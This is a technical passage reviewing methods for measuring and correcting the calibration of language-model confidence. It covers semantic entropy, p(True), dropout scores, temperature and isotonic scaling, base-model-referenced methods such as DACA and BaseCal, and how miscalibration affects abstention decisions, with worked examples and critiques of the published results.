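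PRO is a lower bound on the entropy over all possible answers. Entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, and every answer outside the top $K$ has a probability of at most $p_K$, so using $-\ln p_K$ for those answers can only lower the average. Rearranging the result gives the formula. If the top two answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, PRO is 0.95 nats with $K = 2$. With $K = 1$, it is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69 nats.

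A probability threshold determines how many answers the score uses. Nguyen and colleagues chose this threshold separately for each model and dataset, using about 100 labelled examples, and the values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90.

PRO doesn't need the second model or the comparisons between answers, which can number up to 90 for ten samples. It still samples ten answers per question, and differences in wording matter again, because "Mary Shelley" and "It was Mary Shelley" count as different answers.

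The tests covered five open models from 2023 and 2024 on three datasets of short-answer questions. Average AUROC was 0.739 for PRO, 0.715 for the probability of the most likely answer and 0.618 for semantic entropy. About two thirds of PRO's lead over the most likely answer's probability came from Llama2-13B on two of the datasets. That probability requires only one answer, so the case for generating ten is weak for the other models.

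Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the tests on newer models, possibly because of how Nguyen and colleagues generated the answers. They used diverse beam search, which looks for several different high-probability answers instead of sampling answers at random. As a result, the share of answers with a given meaning no longer estimates the probability of that meaning. They acknowledge that beam search may introduce bias.

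### Agreement on a wrong answer

Semantic entropy does not correct over-confidence. If a wrong meaning has a probability of 0.98, there is an 82% chance ($0.98^{10}$) that ten samples all share it, which gives an entropy of zero, the value for complete certainty. With 100 samples, a different answer would probably appear, but the expected entropy would still be at most 0.098 nats. Post-training can make such cases more common because it concentrates probability on one answer.

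*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if fifteen samples and the greedy answer (generated by always choosing the most probable next token) all have the same wrong meaning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that, in that study, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 for detecting self-consistent errors and 0.88 for other errors, and that self-consistent errors were at least as frequent in larger models as in smaller ones.

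The AUROC of 0.46 follows largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. If the score uses the same fifteen samples, every self-consistent error has an entropy of zero, and no correct answer can have less. Each pair of a correct and a wrong answer is then either tied, which counts as half, or in the wrong order, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. A value of 0.46 would mean that the samples were also unanimous for about 92% of the correct answers.

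The damage this does depends on how often unanimous answers are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of them are wrong in some datasets. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* cites a similar result by Ding for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When more than 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. A fitted mapping could calibrate the confidence of unanimous answers by lowering it to about 0.5 for all of them, but it couldn't separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

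The probabilities of the answer tokens may not help either. In work by Bahuguna that the same paper cites, the answers in samples that disagreed with the majority had a median margin of 20.5 nats, or odds of about 800 million to one. The margin was no larger in samples that agreed with the majority.

Sampling settings can make a model's answers agree more often than its original probabilities would. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) drew five samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 with nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.9. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, this temperature changes them to 0.92 and 0.08. Nucleus sampling then removes the less likely answer, so all five samples agree.

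With these settings, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA. The paper attributes this to the subject of the questions, since models learn common misconceptions and repeat them confidently. That is plausible, but the settings probably also contributed.

Scores based on sampling also assume that the spread of a model's answers reflects how uncertain it is. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* calls this assumption sampling faithfulness and notes that researchers seldom state it. Wagner and Abend argue that a model trained for accuracy should violate the assumption, because such a model should give its best guess every time.

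### Asking the model whether its answer is correct

A score called p(True) puts the question to the model itself. The software shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. It then reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$p(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{"True"})}{P(\text{"True"}) + P(\text{"False"})}$$

In the method Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model judges whether a proposed answer is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" has 0.20, the score is 0.75. Because the model judges one answer at a time, the proposed answer no longer competes with its paraphrases, and several correct answers to the same question can all score close to 1.

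However, p(True) is still a token probability from the same model, so post-training can inflate it too. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the average ECE of p(True) on MMLU was 0.10 for six base models and 0.29 for their instruction-tuned versions in the chat format. These figures cover the confidence in all four options, not only in the model's preferred one.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* compared p(True) with agreement between samples. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model released in 2025 answered 1,500 SimpleQA questions 16 times each. Agreement, the share of replies with the same meaning, had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.596 for p(True) and 0.559 for confidence stated in words.

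The p(True) scores were also inconsistent with one another. If a question has only one correct answer, the probabilities of different answers should add up to at most 1. The sums differed from 1 by 4.1 on average, so the model must often have given high scores to several incompatible answers. Agreement scores add up to 1 by construction, but they changed by an average of 0.16 when the researchers paraphrased a prompt.

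### Confidence in the model's own answers

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The researchers used six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2024 and 2025. For each MMLU question, they presented the four options one at a time, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked for the model's confidence in that option.

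Confidence was measured in three ways: p(True), a percentage stated by the model, and a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers between 0 and 1. Only one of the four options is correct, so the confidences in them should add up to 100%. Averaged over the six models, the totals ranged from about 198% to 315% across the three measures when the options appeared as the model's own replies, and from about 135% to 243% when the same options came from the user.

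The average differences per option indicate which measures lie at the ends of these ranges. When an option appeared as the model's own, p(True) was 15.8 points higher, or 63 points over four options, which matches the difference between the lower ends, 198% and 135%. The stated percentage was 18.1 points higher, or 72 points over four options, which matches the difference between the upper ends, 315% and 243%.

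The models had not chosen most of these options themselves, so the experiment mainly measured the effect of an answer's place in the conversation. In tests with open questions, p(True) was also higher for answers presented as the model's own, by 19.5 points on GSM8K and 9.4 points on TruthfulQA. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a difference of 7.6 points on MMLU. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

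The paper's remedy is to move the answer into the user's message before asking about it. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE of p(True) by 0.098 on average, but by only 0.002 for the smaller Qwen3 model. Part of this improvement may come simply from lower confidence overall, as with the full-response scores on maths problems. A total of 135% is still too high.

### Switching off parts of the network

Dropout randomly switches off a share of a network's units during training to reduce memorisation. If developers leave it on afterwards, the network gives slightly different probabilities each time it processes the same text. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed using this variation to measure uncertainty.

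Ma and colleagues included such a score in their tests on maths word problems. They generated each response normally, kept its text fixed, and processed it several more times with dropout on. This gave them $R$ probability distributions $p_1, \dots, p_R$ for each token of the final answer. They measured the disagreement between these distributions as the entropy of their average $\bar p$ minus the average of their entropies:

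$$\mathrm{BALD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} H(p_r)$$

BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Confidence in a token is 1 minus its BALD value, with a minimum of 0, and confidence in the answer is the average over its tokens.

Suppose one pass gives 12 a probability of 0.95 and 15 a probability of 0.05, and another pass gives the reverse. Each pass has an entropy of 0.20 nats, and their average distribution, an even split, has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Disagreement is the difference, 0.49, so confidence is 0.51. If both passes had given an even split, disagreement would have been zero and confidence 1, because the score measures only changes between passes. The reasoning stays fixed across passes, so the score also can't reflect that another derivation might have led to a different answer.

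The table compares p(True) with the dropout score on GSMHard, the hardest of the three datasets. The last column gives the Brier score obtained by assigning every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, p(True) | ECE, dropout | Brier, dropout | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.152 | 0.252 | 0.228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.258 | 0.251 | 0.078 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
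| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.320 | 0.634 | 0.102 | 0.239 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 0.810 | 0.183 | 0.028 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.701 | 0.285 | 0.188 | 0.248 | 0.210 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, both scores had a lower ECE than the probability of the final number (0.622). Dropout had a lower ECE than p(True) in ten of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

Much of this advantage probably comes from tuning. Ma and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose a dropout rate of 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 for each combination. For Llama-3.1-8B, raising the rate from 0.10 to 0.20 increased the ECE from 0.159 to 0.576 on the GSM8K tuning examples, but reduced it from 0.308 to 0.141 on the GSMHard ones. More dropout causes more disagreement and so lowers confidence, which improves calibration where accuracy is low but worsens it where accuracy is high. Tuning can therefore match the overall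 level of the score to the difficulty of the dataset.

The Brier scores support this explanation. The dropout score did worse than the constant confidence in 13 of the 15 combinations. The constant was set with hindsight, but the 100 tuning examples would have given a fair estimate of it. When Ma and colleagues fitted a correction to labelled answers for Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, p(True) became better calibrated than dropout, with an ECE of 0.057 compared with 0.122.

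The dropout score requires access to the network's internals and takes about five extra passes to become stable. Standard p(True) needs one extra pass over the question and the response. Ma and colleagues also tried a version that adds the true-or-false question directly after the original response, so the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. This cut the tokens to process by 88% on average, and the ECE was the same or lower in 10 of the 15 combinations.

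On GSMHard, the version that needs less compute raised the ECE from 0.333 to 0.465 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.251 to 0.481 for Llama-3.2-3B. A bias towards the model's own answers could explain this, because the answer is still part of the model's own output. But among the other models, the ECE on this dataset fell slightly for DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Thinking, and hardly changed for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

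## Correcting the probabilities after training

Developers can often improve a score's calibration without retraining the model. They fit a correction to answers labelled right or wrong, or use the base model as a reference when they have no labels. Most of these corrections change only the level of a score, so a score that ranks answers poorly will usually still do so.

### Three ways to fit a correction

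Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature $T$ that divides all logits before the softmax. On multiple-choice questions, the labels are the correct options, and the fit minimises the average of $-\ln p$ for those options. With $\beta = 1/T$, the loss on a question with logits $z_i$ and correct option $y$ is

$$-\beta z_y + \ln \sum_i e^{\beta z_i}$$

The derivative of the log loss with respect to the inverse temperature $\beta$ is $\sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$. At the temperature that minimizes the loss, this derivative averages zero over the questions, so the mean logit of the correct options equals the mean of the options' logits weighted by the model's probabilities. This single condition can't ensure that confidence equals accuracy at every confidence level.

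Changing the temperature never changes which option is most probable on a question, but it can change how questions rank by their top probability. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, one question has options with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has one option at 0.50 and ten at 0.05 each. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities are 0.47 for the first question and 0.24 for the second. At 0.5, they are 0.51 and 0.91. AUROC can therefore rise or fall with the temperature, except on two-option questions, where the ranking stays the same.

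Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and needs to know only whether each answer was right. It turns a score $s$ into the confidence

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

The score is often a log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "True" to that of "False". The number $b$ moves all confidences up or down together, which temperature can't do. If $a$ is positive, the ranking of the answers by confidence doesn't change.

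Ma and colleagues applied Platt scaling to p(True) on maths word problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, they obtained $a = 0.53$ and $b = 0.48$ on GSM8K, and $a = 0.57$ and $b = -1.74$ on the harder GSMHard. If $a$ multiplies the log-odds and $b$ is then added, as is usual, a p(True) of 0.9 becomes 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.38 on GSMHard. Most of the difference comes from $b$, which reflects how often the model is right on each dataset.

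Isotonic regression uses the same labels but assumes no formula. It finds the non-decreasing function of the score that comes closest to the labels in squared error. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, and their labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The second and third labels are in decreasing order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the corrected confidences are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can give two answers the same confidence, but it never reverses their order. With so few examples, it produces confidences of exactly 0 and 1, which are almost certainly too extreme for new answers.

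All three methods have trouble when a model is over-confident on some questions and under-confident on others. Suppose half of a set of two-option questions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.8. The first half needs a temperature of 2.6 and the second half needs 0.29. The best single temperature is about 2, which gives confidences of 0.75 and 0.55. Over-confidence in the first half shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05, but under-confidence in the second half grows from 0.20 to 0.25.

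Isotonic regression would give all these answers 0.75, the overall accuracy, because it can't assign a lower confidence to a higher score. Platt scaling could fit both halves exactly with $a = -0.30$ and $b = 1.51$, which reverses their order. None of the methods could help if both halves had the same score, because each uses only the logits or the score, not the topic of the question.

### Labelled examples and transfer

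Ma and colleagues tested five models on three datasets, and isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the final number's token probability in all 15 combinations. It also gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in every combination. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 0.622 to 0.064, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.091.

These low ECEs partly come from giving nearly every answer the same confidence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct originally gave almost all its final numbers a probability near 1. After isotonic regression, its Brier score was 0.059 on GSM8K and 0.217 on GSMHard. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored slightly better, at 0.058 and 0.210. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the corrected probabilities scored better than a constant (0.134 against 0.145), so they still carried some information about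 individual answers.

Fifty labelled examples were enough to improve calibration substantially with Llama-3.1-8B, and GSMHard needed the fewest. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of confident errors in a random sample of hard questions. Fifty answers would contain about 32 errors on GSMHard and 9 on GSM8K. But the size of the initial calibration error may matter more. A sample of 50 estimates accuracy with a standard error of 7 points on GSMHard and 5 points on GSM8K. That is small compared with the initial ECE of 0.622 on GSMHard, but a much larger fraction of the 0.166 on GSM8K.

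They also suggest sampling more of the wrong answers when labels are scarce. Such a sample would make the model look less accurate than it is, so the corrected confidences would be too low unless the fit gave the extra errors less weight.

A correction fitted on one dataset or model can worsen calibration on another. The table shows how ECE changed when Ma and colleagues applied a correction without refitting it. "Llama" is Llama-3.1-8B and "Qwen" is Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Negative numbers are improvements over the uncorrected score.

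| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
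| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

A correction fitted on easy questions usually helps on hard ones, because it lowers confidence, though not by enough. When the correction is fitted on hard questions and applied to easy ones, it can lower confidence far too much. Llama-3.1-8B shows both effects clearly.

Applying the correction fitted on Qwen to Llama raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K from 0.166 to 0.624, although both models answered the same questions. The largest gap in any bin was also 0.624, and the Brier score was 0.534. These three values are consistent with nearly every answer receiving a confidence of 0.20 when 82% of the answers were correct. Qwen's probabilities were almost always extremely close to 1, so below that level the fitted function was probably based on only a few answers, most of them wrong. Llama's slightly lower probabilities would fall in this region.

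Temperature scaling did even worse. Its ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy, so the confidences must have been close to zero. The temperature fitted to Qwen was 3.9, compared with 1.8 for Llama, and it seems to have been applied to the whole vocabulary. Suppose one token leads 100,000 others by 25 logits. Its probability is almost exactly 1 at a temperature of 1, 0.91 at 1.8 and 0.006 at 3.9, where the other tokens together have nearly all the probability. The same effect makes the last row of the table look better than it is, because confidences near zero are closer to Llama's accuracy on GSMHard, which is 35%.

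Temperatures transfer poorly between factual datasets too. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of open questions. ECE was 0.089 higher on average when the temperature came from a different set than the one being tested. A correction is therefore most reliable when it is fitted on labels from the same model and kind of questions it will be used on.

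### The base model as a reference

Labels for medical or legal questions can be expensive because they require expert knowledge. Luo and colleagues avoid them with disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), which uses a base model's probabilities as the target. For each unlabelled question, let $p_i$ be the base model's probability for option $i$, and $q_i(T)$ the post-trained model's probability at temperature $T$. DACA chooses the $T$ that minimises the average of

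$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i(T)}$$

over the questions on which both models choose the same option. This is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities. The base model isn't needed once the temperature is fixed.

Matching the base model on every question would cause under-confidence, because its confidence refers to its own answers. Suppose the two models disagree on 30% of the questions. The base model is right on 20% of these and the post-trained model on 70%. If the base model's overall accuracy is 60%, the post-trained model's is 75%. A well-calibrated base model has an average confidence of 0.60, so a post-trained model that matches it perfectly is under-confident by 0.15. Luo and colleagues observed under-confidence after full matching in several models, including Yi-1.5-9B-Chat on two MMLU subjects. (Their formula for this gap multiplies the disagreement rate by a difference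 in accuracy over all questions, which would give 0.045 here. The difference should cover only the disagreements.)

DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct across the MMLU subjects from 23.68% to 8.60%, while temperature scaling with labels lowered it to 9.75%. This small difference doesn't show that fitting to the base model works better than fitting to labels, because temperature scaling had only a small labelled validation set for each subject. On MedMCQA, which has more questions to fit on, the two methods were nearly equal. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, for example, their ECEs were 3.5% and 3.6%.

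The reference model can belong to another family, so DACA can be used on models whose base versions are not public. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA fell from 21.23% to 6.99% with Gemma-3-12B as the reference, to 7.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, and to 8.0% with Llama-3-8B. DACA needs the option probabilities of the model it corrects, so it wouldn't work with a service that returns only text.

Fitting the temperature only to questions on which the two models agree introduces its own error. Two models are more likely to be right when they agree, so the base model's confidence is probably too low on those questions. The post-trained model is likely to be less accurate on the disagreements, which the fit excludes. The fitted temperature may therefore be too high for the agreements and too low for the disagreements, and good overall calibration may depend on these two errors offsetting each other.

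Luo and colleagues also applied DACA to p(True) on TruthfulQA. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ECE fell from 31.0% to 5.2%, but the corrected score was practically useless because it did slightly worse than a constant confidence of 0.5. Its Brier score was 0.252 and its log loss was 0.698, compared with 0.250 and 0.693 for the constant. For the 14-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, ECE was still 25.4% and 17.5% after the correction.

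### When the best temperature is infinite

The formal argument for leaving out disagreements is overstated. According to Proposition 3.3 in the DACA paper, if a question has $k$ options and the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below $1/k$, the KL divergence is lowest at an infinite temperature, where every option has probability $1/k$.

The proof shows that the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, and approaches $\ln k$ as the temperature grows. It then assumes that the cross-entropy always decreases as the temperature rises. The result would follow if this were true, but the two limits don't rule out a minimum at a finite temperature.

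The exact condition is easy to derive. Let $g_i$ be the post-trained model's logits, and again write $\beta = 1/T$. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to $\beta$ is

$$\sum_i q_i g_i - \sum_i p_i g_i$$

The divergence is convex in $\beta$, so its minimum is at $\beta = 0$ exactly when this derivative is zero or positive there. At $\beta = 0$ all the $q_i$ equal $1/k$, and the condition becomes

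$$\sum_i p_i g_i \le \frac{1}{k}\sum_i g_i$$

The average of the post-trained logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, must not exceed their unweighted average. With two options, this holds whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice a probability below one half, so the proposition is correct in that case.

The proposition can fail with three options. Suppose the post-trained logits are 4, 3 and 0, and the base model's probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The base model gives the post-trained model's top choice a probability below one third, as the proposition requires. The average of the logits weighted by the base model's probabilities is 3.0, which is higher than their plain average of 2.33, so the best temperature is finite. It is about 3.6, which gives probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16.

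Cases like this are probably common, because the base model will often give the highest probability to the option that the post-trained model ranks second. The practical conclusion is less affected, since 3.6 is still a high temperature. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature to only the questions on which Yi-1.5-9B-Chat and its base model disagreed, the temperature kept rising to a very high value. When many questions share a temperature, the condition applies to the averages over all of them, so the optimum for the set can be infinite even if it is finite for some of the questions.

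### BaseCal and Dual-Align

DACA works only with a fixed list of options. Tan and colleagues extended the approach to open questions with BaseCal, which also uses a base model. In its first version, the post-trained model writes an answer, and the base model then processes the same question and answer. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This takes an extra pass through a second model of the same size.

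The second version avoids that pass. It uses unlabeled questions to train a linear map from the post-trained model's final hidden states to those of the base model. The base model's output layer converts the mapped states into token probabilities, which again give the confidence. Neither version changes the generated answer. The first needs only the base model's weights and the text of the post-trained model's answer, while the second also needs the post-trained model's hidden states.

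In later work, Luo and colleagues proposed Dual-Align, which keeps the single temperature but chooses it from all the questions. It builds on their layer-by-layer comparison of base and instruct models, and finds the layer where the difference between the two grows most sharply. From that layer onwards, it takes the logits of the predicted option, applies a softmax across layers, and computes the entropy of the result. The loss for a question combines two aims:

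$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL} + w\,(S_{\text{post}}(T) - S_{\text{base}})^2$$

Here KL is the divergence that DACA uses, $S$ is the entropy across layers, and $w$ is the size of the sharp increase, on a scale from 0 to 1. Questions on which the models diverge abruptly therefore contribute mainly through the entropy.

The table compares the ECE of these methods on MMLU, in per cent. All the models are instruction-tuned versions from 2024 or 2025.

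| Model | Tested by | Uncorrected | DACA | BaseCal, extra pass | BaseCal, linear map | Dual-Align | Temperature with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tan and colleagues | 10.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 | – | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tan and colleagues | 25.7 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 8.9 | – | 22.6 |
| Olmo2-7B | Tan and colleagues | 24.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 | – | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Luo and colleagues | 10.8 | 7.8 | – | – | 2.9 | 1.5 |
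| Qwen2.5-14B | Luo and colleagues | 16.7 | 5.1 | – | – | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Luo and colleagues | 23.8 | 16.8 | – | – | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Two of the labelled results are hard to believe. DACA also only picks a temperature, and it reached 7.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. A fit with labels should be able to find a similar temperature, but its result was 22.6%. Either that fit went wrong or it used a different score, so the table doesn't show that BaseCal outperforms fitting with labels on MMLU.

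On the open questions, fitting a temperature with labels worked clearly better than BaseCal. Averaged over three models and all five datasets, ECE was 0.370 without correction, 0.186 with BaseCal's linear map, 0.164 with its extra pass and 0.087 with the temperature fitted with labels. BaseCal did best on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, its extra-pass version had ECEs between 0.21 and 0.32.

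This pattern suggests that BaseCal lowers confidence by a similar amount everywhere. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the extra pass reduced ECE by between 0.23 and 0.28 on all four sets of open questions. If nearly all the bins were over-confident before and after, average confidence fell by the same amounts. A uniform drop might occur because a base model assigns lower probability to the phrasing of a chat model's answer, whether or not the answer is correct. The linear map had one clear advantage over a temperature fitted with labels, since its average ECE hardly changed when the training questions came from another dataset.

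Dual-Align came close to the labelled temperature on the three models in the table, but its advantage over DACA was smaller for other sizes of Qwen2.5. With 7 billion parameters, ECE was 9.4% for Dual-Align and 10.3% for DACA. With 32 billion, it was 9.2% for Dual-Align and 11.0% for DACA. Because Dual-Align produces a single temperature, it can't correct any error that a labelled temperature can't.

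Luo and colleagues' explanation is also flawed, because a low entropy across layers means that the logit is much larger in a few layers than in the others. They read it as a sign of rigid confidence that stays much the same from layer to layer, but if the logit were the same in every layer, the softmax would be uniform and the entropy would be at its maximum.

Their tests of the components give stronger support for the combined loss than for the search for a layer. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, matching the base model's probabilities on every question gave an ECE of 10.3%, hardly better than no correction. Matching only the entropy gave 6.1%. Choosing the layer separately for each question gave 2.4%. Always starting the entropy calculation three quarters of the way through the network gave 2.8%, a difference within the reported variation between runs.

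### Building calibration into training

Further training can change the answers as well as the probabilities, so it can fix problems that temperature scaling can't, though it may also make the model worse at its task. The direct method is fine-tuning on labelled questions with a cross-entropy loss. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, this lowered ECE to between 2.4% and 6.5%, about the range that DACA reached without labels on MedMCQA. The models and questions differ, so the figures don't show which method is better.

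Bilevel optimisation treats calibration as a second problem around ordinary training. The inner problem fits the model's weights $\theta$ with a setting $\lambda$ held fixed, and the outer problem chooses $\lambda$ to reduce the loss on separate labelled questions:

$$\min_\lambda L_{\text{held-out}}\bigl(\theta^*(\lambda)\bigr), \qquad \theta^*(\lambda) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta, \lambda)$$

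Suppose $\lambda$ softens the training labels on two-option questions, giving the correct option a target of $1-\lambda$ and the other a target of $\lambda$. If the model answers 95% of the training questions correctly, the inner loss is lowest at a confidence of $0.95 - 0.9\lambda$. If it answers only 80% of the held-out questions correctly, solving the outer problem gives $\lambda = 0.17$, which lowers the confidence to 0.80. The result again depends on the held-out questions resembling those in actual use, and solving the outer problem takes more computation than fitting a temperature, because the best weights change with $\lambda$.

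Reinforcement learning can include calibration in the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the model's confidence $c$ and that 1 or 0. This penalty is the Brier score, so if the answer is correct with probability $q$, the confidence that maximizes expected reward is $c = q$. The expected reward is then $q - q(1-q) = q^2$. This rises with $q$, so the model cannot increase its expected reward by choosing a worse answer to reduce the penalty.

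That result assumes that the model reports its confidence separately, for example in words. If $c$ is the probability of the sampled answer itself, accuracy and calibration compete. Take the earlier case in which answer A is correct on 60% of questions and B on the rest. If the model answers A with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$-0.2 + 1.4p - p^2$$

which is highest at $p = 0.7$. The reward for correctness alone would push $p$ to 1, and the penalty alone would hold it at 0.6. A larger weight on the penalty brings the optimum closer to 0.6, but the model then gives the less likely answer more often. Training a separate statement of confidence, as Jenane and colleagues did, avoids this conflict, but it leaves the token probabilities of the answer without any direct incentive to be calibrated.

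## What miscalibration does to decisions and to evaluations

A calibration error does harm only when it changes what someone does with an answer. Suppose a program earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If an answer is correct with probability $q$, giving it earns on average

$$q - 4(1-q) = 5q - 4$$

This is positive only when $q$ is above 0.8. With a penalty of $c$ points instead of 4, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$, which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.99 for a penalty of 99.

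If the score is 0.9 but only 70% of such answers are correct, the program answers and loses 0.5 points per answer. If the score is 0.6 but 90% of such answers are correct, the program abstains and misses out on 0.5 points per abstention. The two losses are equal, but under-confidence is harder to notice because users see wrong answers, while nobody learns that a withheld answer was correct unless someone grades the withheld answers.

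A large calibration error can do less harm than a small one. A score of 0.99 with an accuracy of 85% is too high by 0.14, but it does no harm here because answering is the right decision anyway. A score of 0.81 with an accuracy of 75% is too high by only 0.06, but acting on it loses 0.25 points per answer. Expected calibration error (ECE) therefore doesn't show how much harm a model's miscalibration will do in a particular use.

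### Scores as probabilities and scores as rankings

Calculating a threshold from costs requires a calibrated score, and so does forecasting the number of errors. If 1,000 answers each have a score of 0.95, someone who trusts the scores will expect 50 errors, but will get 200 if accuracy is 80%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that in systems that chain several models, one component's over-confident mistakes pass into the next step. If each of five independent steps has a score of 0.95 but an accuracy of 85%, the scores imply a 77% chance that all five are right, while the real chance is 44%.

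Comparing confidence scores across models also requires calibration. Suppose model A gives its answers a score of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, while model B gives its answers 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. A program that picks the answer with the higher score will always choose model A, even though model B is right more often.

For other uses, a ranking is enough. A company that can check only a tenth of its answers by hand has to find the least certain tenth, and halving every score would not change which answers those are. But the ranking doesn't show how many errors remain in the other nine tenths.

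Developers can also choose a threshold by trying several on labelled answers. The score then doesn't have to be calibrated, but the conditions have to stay the same. Kim and Kang found that a threshold does not carry over between prompts, because changing the prompt greatly changes the average score of the same answers. The score also depends on where the answer came from. When scored under the prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence, answers the model had written under that prompt averaged 0.187 higher than answers it had written under a different one. A threshold set on a model's own answers would probably reject too many answers from elsewhere.

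### Chat models that are miscalibrated but still rank answers

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) found evidence that over-confident probabilities can still be useful. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, they tested 14 chat models from 2023 and 2024 on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with two wordings of the prompt. The models answered with a letter and no explanation, and the score was the probability of that letter. Most models were clearly over-confident. Their accuracy had no statistically significant correlation with calibration error (−0.21) but a strong correlation with AUROC (0.83).

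They then let the models abstain when the probability was below a threshold, which they chose for each model using only 20 labelled questions. The table shows six models' scores in points per 100 questions, where a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 2.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Score, always answering | Score, with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
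| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 0.694 | −25.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 0.616 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

Abstention raised the scores of all 14 models, but some of the largest gains mean little because five models, including Falcon 7B, still scored below 0, which is what a model gets by never answering. When the penalty for a wrong answer was only 1 point, the two most accurate models gained almost nothing (0.3 points for GPT-4 Turbo and none for Llama 3 70B), presumably because few of their answers had less than a 50% chance of being correct.

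The experiment is also relevant to whether raw logits hold extra information. For 10 of the 12 open models, the largest logit had a lower AUROC than the largest probability. For these models, the level of the logits was therefore less informative than the differences between them, although LogTokU combines several logits and might do better.

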